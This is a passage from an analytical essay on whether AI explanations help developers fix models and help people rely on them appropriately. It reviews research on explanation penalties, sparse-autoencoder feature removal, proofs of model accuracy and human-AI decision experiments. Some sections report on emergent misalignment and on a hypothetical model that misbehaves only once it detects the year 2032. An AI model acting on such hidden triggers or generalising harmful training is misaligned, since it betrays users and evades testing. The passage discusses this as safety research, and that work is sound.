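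Suppose a network is 90% confident in the right answer for one photograph, but relies on a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.03. With λ₁ = 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues mostly used, the penalty for that pixel is 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9. The first term adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, for a total of 1.01. If the network stops using the pixel and its confidence drops to 60%, the penalty disappears and the first term rises to 0.51, so training favours the less confident network because its total is lower.

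Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. An ordinary network got 96% of the test images right. They then put a small grey square in a corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. A network trained on these images got only 55% right. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to its original level.

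λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally tune such settings on held-out data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. The marking also takes work. In one experiment with simple coloured images, they needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the dataset, to make the network switch to a different rule, though 50 were enough when every training batch included some marked examples.

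They also tried a version in which no person marks the inputs. Instead, a program trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains a second network to avoid relying on them. After a few rounds, an expert picks the network whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, accuracy was back to normal by the second network. The developer could probably also choose between the networks by testing them on data from another source, without reading any explanations.

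### Correcting a network's explanations

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) put an expert into the training loop. The system picks an image and shows the expert the network's prediction and an explanation of it. The expert corrects the label if it is wrong, or marks any part of the explanation that should not affect the prediction. The network then trains again with this correction, and the loop repeats.

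The correction can be added to training as a penalty similar to Ross and colleagues', or as counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but random values in the marked parts. On pictures of clothes with misleading patches in the corners, the uncorrected network had a test accuracy of 48%. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty, which constrains the explanation. The counterexamples also relied on the explanation, which had shown which pixels to randomise. The expert was simulated and marked every wrong part correctly, so real experts would probably do worse.

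Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognised horses by the source tag, the fault Lapuschkin and colleagues had found in an older classifier. The network stopped focusing on the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs had tags too, so some of the drop probably occurred because the network relied on them less. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would have rejected the correction.

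Their main example was a network that detected a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Its images covered many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light, and it was 99% accurate. But for infected leaves, it used the gel under the disc, even when the leaf had visible spots. A plant biologist marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, and the retrained network used the leaf instead. Its accuracy on the ordinary test fell to 95%. However, when the researchers replaced the background of the test images with an average colour, the old network scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%.

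The same method failed on a second network, which used only ordinary colour images. The researchers knew the cause and tried different settings for the penalty, but the network kept using the background. They think the leaf was harder to judge from these images because the most useful wavelengths were outside the visible range. They might have solved the problem more crudely by painting over the background in every image, but the network would then have had to rely on what the leaf showed in visible light.

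### Removing features from inside a model

Marking pixels doesn't work for a fault such as relying on a person's gender, because gender may show up anywhere in a text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) removed such a fault by editing a model's internal features. The researchers used a small language model, with 70 million parameters, to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted occupation perfectly.

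With sparse autoencoders, they found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the occupation, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
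|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, with no explanation | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier did worst on out of the four groups, which include male nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in the middle column.

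This is a large improvement, and it required no biographies of male nurses or female professors. A developer who has those biographies can get the same result by training on them. The edit is therefore most useful when such data don't exist, for instance when each class comes from a different source, as in the COVID-19 datasets. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, and they knew what the shortcut was because they had built the dataset. Someone who didn't know might have kept some of the 55 features, though so many about gender would be hard to miss.

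Removing features can also help just because a model with fewer features is less likely to overfit. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) partly tests for this. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data during training improved a clinical language model's performance, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made it worse. So it matters which features are blocked. Blocking the same number of *random* features would have been a better control, because losing relevant features should hurt performance anyway.

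### Using internal analysis to train language models

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to predict what a language model would learn from Dolci, a public dataset that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training makes the model favour the preferred kind. The researchers compared the features active in the two replies to make their predictions. For behaviours found across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, compared with 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt.

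One prediction was that the data would teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and standard training did make the models refuse fewer of them. To correct this, the researchers changed the reward that training maximises from r(x, y) to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y),

where s measures, from the model's internals, how strongly reply y to prompt x expresses some concept. A positive λ discourages the concept and a negative λ encourages it. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the most consistent way to get more refusals of harmful requests without more refusals of harmless ones. The models also kept much of the accuracy they gained from standard training.

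The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, a remedy that doesn't use the model's internals. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction, and then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. This gave no consistent improvement. The results are fairly good evidence that internal analysis can improve how a model is trained. But developers who ran the same public safety tests before and after training would also have noticed the fault, and could have added examples of good refusals. Bhalla and colleagues did not compare their method with this approach.

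They had less success with four narrower faults. After standard training, the model was more likely to flatter users who asked about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise test questions from well-known benchmarks and invent links to resources on sensitive subjects. The best remedy reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. The model still learned some of the fan fiction behaviour after the researchers removed the matching examples. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage.

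Another Goodfire team used a model's internals to reduce its false claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of a model with 12 billion parameters to detect claims that were probably false and to score the model's attempts to correct them. They then used the scores as rewards in further training. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led to fewer false claims in the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

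As a baseline, the researchers asked the model to grade its own corrections in words. When the system could choose from 256 attempts at each correction, choosing with the probes led to a successful correction nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by the model's written grades. Grading with the probes cost about $3,800 for most of the training, compared with an estimated $344,000 for grading with a larger model that had web search. However, the probes had learned from that larger model's labels, and like other probes, they use the smaller model's internals without explaining them.

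The closest thing to a direct comparison is *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which tests several remedies for emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a language model on a narrow harmful task also makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. One remedy uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Another mixes examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Each reduced the misalignment by about 95% on average. Preparing the persona vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor, while the extra examples lengthened training. The researchers still preferred carefully selected safety examples, partly because the model could then learn harmless new tasks normally.

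### Improving models without explanations

This result fits the view that explanations have contributed little to the progress of deep learning. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to be useful, say that current improvements come largely through trial and error. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, rather than as the reason for changing a model's training or design.

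In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the deep network by Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error of about 16%, while the best entry without this kind of network had 26.2%. Zeiler and Fergus credited the success of such networks to millions of labelled examples, fast graphics processors and better ways to prevent overfitting. None of these required anyone to know what a network's features meant. The later redesign based on pictures of the features reduced the error by at most 1.6 points, compared with about ten for the 2012 network.

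Adding examples also works very well when developers can get the right ones. It worked for the occupation classifier, the clothes and emergent misalignment. But for Caruana's pneumonia model, more patients from ordinary hospitals would only have strengthened the asthma pattern. Developers would have needed asthmatic patients who had not received intensive care, and no hospital should withhold care to collect that data. In a readable model, a doctor can find the asthma term and the developers can change it.

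Developers also have to know which examples to add. Often they don't need an explanation for this, because they can collect cases like the ones the model got wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues think this approach scales less well than understanding the model first. The evidence so far doesn't establish that they are right, though an explanation can save data or computing in particular cases. Orgad and colleagues mention a robotics project that estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot's performance. The project matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data.

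### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether explanations help developers improve models, researchers would have to give two groups the same faulty model and the same amount of time. If one group spends a week examining the model's features, the other should get a week to collect examples, change the prompt and retrain. Researchers would also have to count the computing and data each group used. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing a model's reports about itself into its training data worked better than inoculation prompting. It notes that the comparison covered effectiveness but not resources, since the method added up to 50% more training examples while inoculation added none.

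The group without explanations also has to be good at questioning the model. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much an internal method can add to what someone knows from a model's answers and its own description of its rule. If good questions can reveal the whole rule, an internal method adds nothing. If the group asks poor questions, a study might therefore credit an internal method with something the group would have found with better prompts.

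Both groups should work on the same faults, and on many of them. Researchers usually plant the faults themselves, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily internal methods detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on how the researchers trained it into the model. Even regenerating the training data for the same behaviour made the behaviour harder to detect. A study with one planted fault could therefore favour either group by accident. Ideally, the faults should include some that arose naturally. The final test should be on cases that neither group has seen, and it should also check whether the repair damaged anything else.

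Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose developers fix half the faults without explanations and 60% with them. Researchers would need nearly 400 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If explanations raised the success rate to 80%, about 40 attempts per group would be enough. Few laboratories could pay skilled developers for 800 week-long attempts, but AI agents could make them instead, much as an AI investigator did the searching in AuditBench. The result would then apply to AI agents, which may read explanations better or worse than people do.

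## Are accuracy and explainability opposed, independent or linked?

Rudin recommends that developers build a model they can understand from the start, instead of explaining a black box and then repairing it. Such a model may be less accurate, and London's case for unexplained black boxes depends on this being true for at least some tasks. Some researchers think it is nearly always true, others think it rarely is, and a few results suggest that accuracy and explainability rise together.

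### Where complex models do better

Suppose people with higher incomes repay their loans more often, but only up to about £40,000. A single weight for income can't represent this levelling off, but a curve can. A model with a separate curve for every combination of age, region and debt might be more accurate still, but nobody would read them all. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, state the general claim that for *some* real tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa.

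The claim seems right for images and language. Researchers spent decades designing features for these tasks by hand, and then networks that learn their own features did much better, as in the 2012 ImageNet competition. The best entry without such a network wasn't easy to read either. Crook and colleagues suggest that hand-designed features fall short because people can recognise a sparrow and point to its beak and throat, but can't define a beak in terms of pixels. Even if people could define some useful features, there might be too many to write down. The many failed attempts to build a readable model that does as well support the claim, but they don't prove that such a model is impossible.

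Rudin has a partial counterexample for images. Chen, Li and colleagues add a layer to a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, and the answer is a weighted sum of these similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. People can read the last step, which, unlike a heatmap, produces the answer. But the earlier layers, which compute the similarities, are still a black box. If the network matched two throats because of the lighting, the explanation would show the two throats but not that lighting was the reason they matched.

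### Where simple models keep up

The trade-off is much weaker for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as age or missed payments. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that deep networks often do no better than simple models when this kind of data is properly prepared.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that needs more than 130 inputs and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules instead. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

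CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A list of three rules with 10% error scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15 for a list of eight rules with 7% error. By choosing λ, developers decide how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list.

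The comparison with COMPAS suggests that a long secret questionnaire adds little to three rules. It is weak evidence that three rules can match a deep network, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. Her other evidence is more relevant. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well. Caruana's readable pneumonia model also apparently recovered most of the small advantage that neural networks had over logistic regression on the same patients.

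Interpreting a model can help researchers make the next one more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved performance significantly. A benchmark with a fixed dataset would not measure this improvement. The most accurate models the team found were sparse.

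### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a general argument for expecting accurate, readable models in many fields. It concerns the *Rashomon set*, the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f for which

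L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error people will accept. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all the possible models that belong to this set.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1,000 are nearly as accurate as the best, so the ratio is 1%, and 500 are simple enough to read. If simplicity has nothing to do with accuracy, each simple model has a 1% chance of being nearly as accurate as the best. The chance that none of the 500 is that accurate is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so at least one almost certainly is. If only 100 of the 100,000 models were that accurate, the chance that at least one of the 500 simple models was among them would fall to about 39%.

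Semenova and colleagues do a similar calculation that also allows for chance in the training data. For 99% confidence, they need 526 simple models if the ratio is 1%, and 5,156 if it is 0.1%.

The weak point is the assumption that simple models are like a random draw from all models. Semenova and colleagues call this assumption artificial, but suggest that it may roughly describe how some simple models relate to complex ones. For example, many linear models with long decimal weights closely resemble one with rounded weights. The researchers also prove a version of the result that replaces the random draw with conditions on how well simple models approximate complex ones. The random-draw assumption seems very implausible for images, because nearly all simple models made of short rules about single pixels are terrible at recognising birds.

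People can rarely count the accurate models for a dataset (the Rashomon set) directly, so Semenova and colleagues propose an indirect sign that there are many. If several quite different methods reach about the same accuracy, the set may well be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 datasets they tried, allowing more complex models reduced the error at first. Beyond some point, the error barely changed and accurate models became a smaller share of the total.

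Noise may explain why this happens so often with tables. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, such as losing a job next year, which no model can learn from the loan application. Luck matters much less when a model identifies a bird in a photograph. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that people who suspect their data is noisy can expect simpler models to perform well, even if they don't know how noisy it is.

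Crook and colleagues object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones usually contain a simple model. They also point out that a decision tree becomes unreadable if it grows large enough, and that a readable model may exist without anyone being able to find it. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard. CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but it may not be as fast on other datasets.

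Crook and colleagues therefore add time as a third quantity. A team with a year may find a model that is both more accurate and more readable than any it could build in a week. But the team could also use that year to analyse a black box, so a fair comparison has to give both approaches the same resources. Crook and colleagues don't directly dispute Rudin's advice to invest in readable models where the stakes are high. I don't think the Rashomon argument by itself adds much to that advice, since it depends on facts about the dataset that people mostly learn by trying to build such models.

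### Are simple models easier to understand?

In a 2022 study of two real policy settings, Bell and colleagues found that people could understand black-box models as well as supposedly interpretable ones, and that there was no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy. They asked people to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important feature and rate their own understanding. The results are evidence against an assumption behind this whole debate, that short trees and linear models are easier to understand than networks. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models have weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information about a model can confuse people and make them do worse.

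Bell and colleagues found that readable models may not be any better understood than black boxes. This supports the view that accuracy and explainability are independent, but for a different reason from Rudin's. She thinks readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Bell and colleagues' result fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of explainability, which depends on what people can do with an explanation. It matters less for Lipton's definition, because a doctor can check every term of a short model for patterns like the asthma one even if most users find the terms confusing.

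### Do better models have better explanations?

Jia, Frank and colleagues reported in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality* (2021) that explanation quality rises with accuracy. They trained seven kinds of image network on two tasks, sorting photographs of birds into 200 categories and detecting kahikatea, a New Zealand tree. They then applied four feature attribution methods to each network.

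They scored each explanation by comparing it with a region people had marked in the image, either a box around the bird or an expert's outline of the trees. The score is the chance that a random pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.52 to 0.75 for birds and 0.67 to 0.79 for trees, depending on the attribution method.

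Seven networks are too few to establish much. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight does. The bird result depends heavily on AlexNet, which was by far the least accurate network. Without it, the four correlations fall to between about −0.5 and 0.15. On the trees, the best network classified only six more of the 108 test images correctly than the worst.

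Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training and found that explanation quality and accuracy were positively correlated in every case. But many quantities rise steadily as a network trains, and any two that do will be correlated.

This result follows partly from how the study measures explanation quality. A heatmap scores higher if it highlights the bird, and a network that uses the bird is more likely to classify it correctly. The measure doesn't test whether the heatmap is faithful, so if a network recognised ducks by the water around them, an unfaithful heatmap highlighting the duck would score higher than a faithful one highlighting the water. More accurate networks wouldn't necessarily score higher, though, because a network could be very accurate by using the background, as the horse classifier was with its source tags. The study is therefore better read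 as weak evidence that more accurate networks rely more on the right part of the image, at least on these two tasks.

That could still be useful for choosing between models. Jia and colleagues selected versions of a network by a weighted average of accuracy and explanation quality on a small validation set. With the best weighting, this improved test accuracy by about 0.25 to 0.9 percentage points for six of the seven networks. However, they identified the best weighting from the test results, and the method used extra information from the experts' outlines.

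### Proving that a model is accurate

Mathematical proof links accuracy and explainability more exactly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove statements such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs".

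Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads the model's weights and calculates a number b. The second is a mathematical argument that b can never exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program needs.

The simplest program runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, inputs, and running them all takes about 141 trillion operations. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. It is also the longest of the proofs, because without knowing how the model works, one can't infer its answer on one input from its answers on others, so every input must be checked. Each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

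To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the model works. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each input contributes to the output. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, they get about 77% and 23% of the attention, with almost nothing left for much smaller ones. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention, so it usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers has little effect.

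The first shortcut replaces complicated sequences with simpler ones. For example, the researchers proved that the model gets (10, 30, 50, 20) right if it gets right all the related sequences in which 10 and 30 don't appear together, such as (10, 10, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20). They could prove this because the model mixes its inputs in a weighted average. The program therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, so it checks at most roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. It also assumes the worst order for each combination.

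A second shortcut uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The program can then group together all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case for the group. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
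| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are the same in every row, so the lower guarantees come entirely from the shortcuts. Each shortcut replaces an exact calculation with a worst case, and these worst cases may not be able to happen together. Suppose the model's margin of victory is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 50, the parts are 10 and 0, and when it is 51, they are 0 and 10. The margin is 10 both times, but adding the minimums of the two parts guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without that step, the last guarantee in the table would be 34.9%.

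The guarantee also depended on whether the explanation was right. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a model works. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, because a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak or require a lot of computation to prove it, but can't make it false.

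Understanding these models better raises the accuracy that people can prove with a proof of a given length. The models were already about 99.9% accurate before anyone had explained them. Ordinary testing would also have given a better figure than the two shorter proofs. A tester who tried 3,000 random sequences would expect two or three errors, which is enough for 95% confidence that the accuracy is above about 99.7%. The proofs offer certainty instead of confidence, but both results apply only to the stated distribution of inputs, in which every sequence is equally likely.

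The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover effects that nobody can explain. If 100 such effects each add or subtract 1 at random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 10. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show why they cancel. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention mechanism separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical error instead of worst-case guarantees.

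### Estimating behaviour without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, is trying to do this. It wants to use a network's structure to estimate its average behaviour more accurately than running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the chance of each condition roughly, and multiplying those estimates gives the chance of a catastrophe.

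The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. An explanation of the model's structure would have to rule that out.

ARC is strict about what counts as using structure. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow about a million combinations, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 combinations and gets an output of 1 every time. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's kind of estimator would add only those 100 results to its initial estimate, giving about 0.0001, unless it also received an explanation of why the other outputs should be 1. Without a good explanation, such an estimator can be much worse than ordinary testing. ARC hypothesizes that there is always an explanation good enough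 for the estimator to at least match testing.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights. A single unit that computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) illustrates the basic idea. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation doesn't require running the unit, whereas an average over 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.03.

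Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve. The method tracks the averages, the correlations between units and a limited number of further corrections, updating them layer by layer. For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy.

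The advantage can be larger for rare events, where the 3/n bound limits ordinary testing. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as many operations as N random runs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that this matters for safety because a failure that is extremely rare in testing may become common under distribution shift. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

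However, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) explanations may not make a model explainable to people. ARC expects the explanation of a trained network to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read it instead of a person. If this works, it would show that a model's structure helps to establish its reliability, but it would also weaken the case that people have to understand the model.

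Both lines of work are still far from large models. Gross and colleagues studied one-layer transformers with about 8,000 weights on a task with a known correct answer, while the language models in AuditBench have 70 billion weights. ARC's example with 256 units per layer has about 330,000 random weights, so the network doesn't do anything useful. ARC's method gets worse with depth, and ARC notes that it often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. In separate tests on small language models, methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations beat plain random sampling at estimating how likely rare outputs were. But the best methods ran the models on inputs more likely to produce those outputs.

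Training creates patterns that the current method would miss. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer, but had not solved the problem. ARC hopes to record new patterns as training creates them, because finding them afterwards may be impossible in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

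## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

When a mistake could seriously harm someone, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the model's output. Buijsman (2026) builds on this, accepting for the sake of argument London and Krishnan's view that results are what matter. The results depend on the person's decision, and people can ignore a model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. A more accurate model may therefore not improve the results, or may make them worse. If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want them.

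He also thinks explanations help people correct mistakes afterwards, because they have to know the reasoning behind a decision to object to it. He hopes explanations will help developers fix models too, but admits this may be partly wishful thinking.

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

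### Judging hotel reviews

Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. Buijsman reports that the model was 86% accurate, but that people scored 55.5% without it and 53.9% with it. He adds that when the model disagreed with them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. He concludes that the model's accuracy made no difference because people didn't follow it.

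The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. The model was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of the 16 that each person saw. Someone who always followed it would have scored 50%. The 72% figure also covers only the disagreements in which the person was right.

The researchers included so many wrong answers because they wanted to measure two rates separately:

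- relative AI reliance = (times people switched to the model's right answer) / (times they were wrong and the model was right)
- relative self-reliance = (times people kept their own right answer) / (times they were right and the model was wrong)

About half of the 199 participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. The results were:

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
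|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched when the model was wrong | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy before seeing the model's answer | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing it | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw no explanations switched almost equally often whether the model was right or wrong, while those who saw explanations switched about 8 points more often when it was right. The rise in correct switching was only just statistically significant, and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. Still, people who saw explanations gained 2.5 points from the advice while the others lost 1.6, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Buijsman doesn't mention this result, although it supports him better than the one he cites.

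Even so, an improvement of this size may not be enough for a person with explanations to beat the model. In the earlier example, the radiologist is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, the model is right on 940, and they disagree on 100. If she responded to advice as the people without explanations did, she would get about 912 scans right. With explanations she would get about 918, which is more than she gets alone but fewer than the model gets. If she kept 70% of her 30 right answers among the disagreements, she would have to accept more than 70% of the model's 70 corrections to beat it.

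Telling people how accurate a model is might be a simpler remedy. Buijsman cites a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model only slightly more often when told it was 95% accurate (81% of the time) than when told it was 60% accurate (75%). But *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another hotel-review experiment and found that people did better with a statement of the model's accuracy than with heatmaps. The statement helped them tell when the model was likely to do better than they would, as Krishnan would expect.

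### Recruiters with a better model

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, describes an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each evaluated 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or perfect. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was and had practised using it on eight applications, with feedback.

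Recruiters with the 85% model were less accurate than those with the 75% model. Those with the 85% model spent less time on each application and were more likely to choose the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker model's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both had the stronger model.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a formal model of effort. Suppose that studying an application carefully always leads to the right decision, but the recruiter finds it worth the effort only if it raises their chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. They will then study an application only when the AI leaves them less than 80% sure. If the AI leaves them 75% sure about every candidate, they study every application and make no mistakes, whereas if it leaves them 85% sure, they follow it without looking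 and get 15% wrong.

However, real recruiters are not that good when they try. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker model and 74.4% with the better one, so the two models led to almost the same accuracy. The recruiters with the weaker model did significantly better only on a measure that also counted their confidence, and that difference was barely significant. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also points out that the instructions described the two models differently, for example as making "some" mistakes or "a few", which may have affected how people behaved.

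If Collins is right about the figures, the recruiters with the better model would have scored about 85% by always following it, and they lost over ten points by overruling it. "Falling asleep" then describes their mistake poorly, and a critic of explanations could conclude, contrary to Buijsman, that the firm should let the model decide. Buijsman's argument therefore works best where a person has to make the decision anyway. He notes that the EU's AI Act, among other rules, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

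Letting the model decide is also riskier if its accuracy later falls. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. According to Buijsman, people solving reasoning puzzles relied more on the chatbot if it gave only answers, and kept relying on it just as much after it began to make more mistakes. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall. Buijsman says that explanations seem to reduce this risk, but what he calls explanations were apparently Spatola's instructions. Instructions teach people about the puzzle, so they might notice a wrong answer without understanding anything about the chatbot.

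### Explanations that make checking easier

The best-known evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation is about as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

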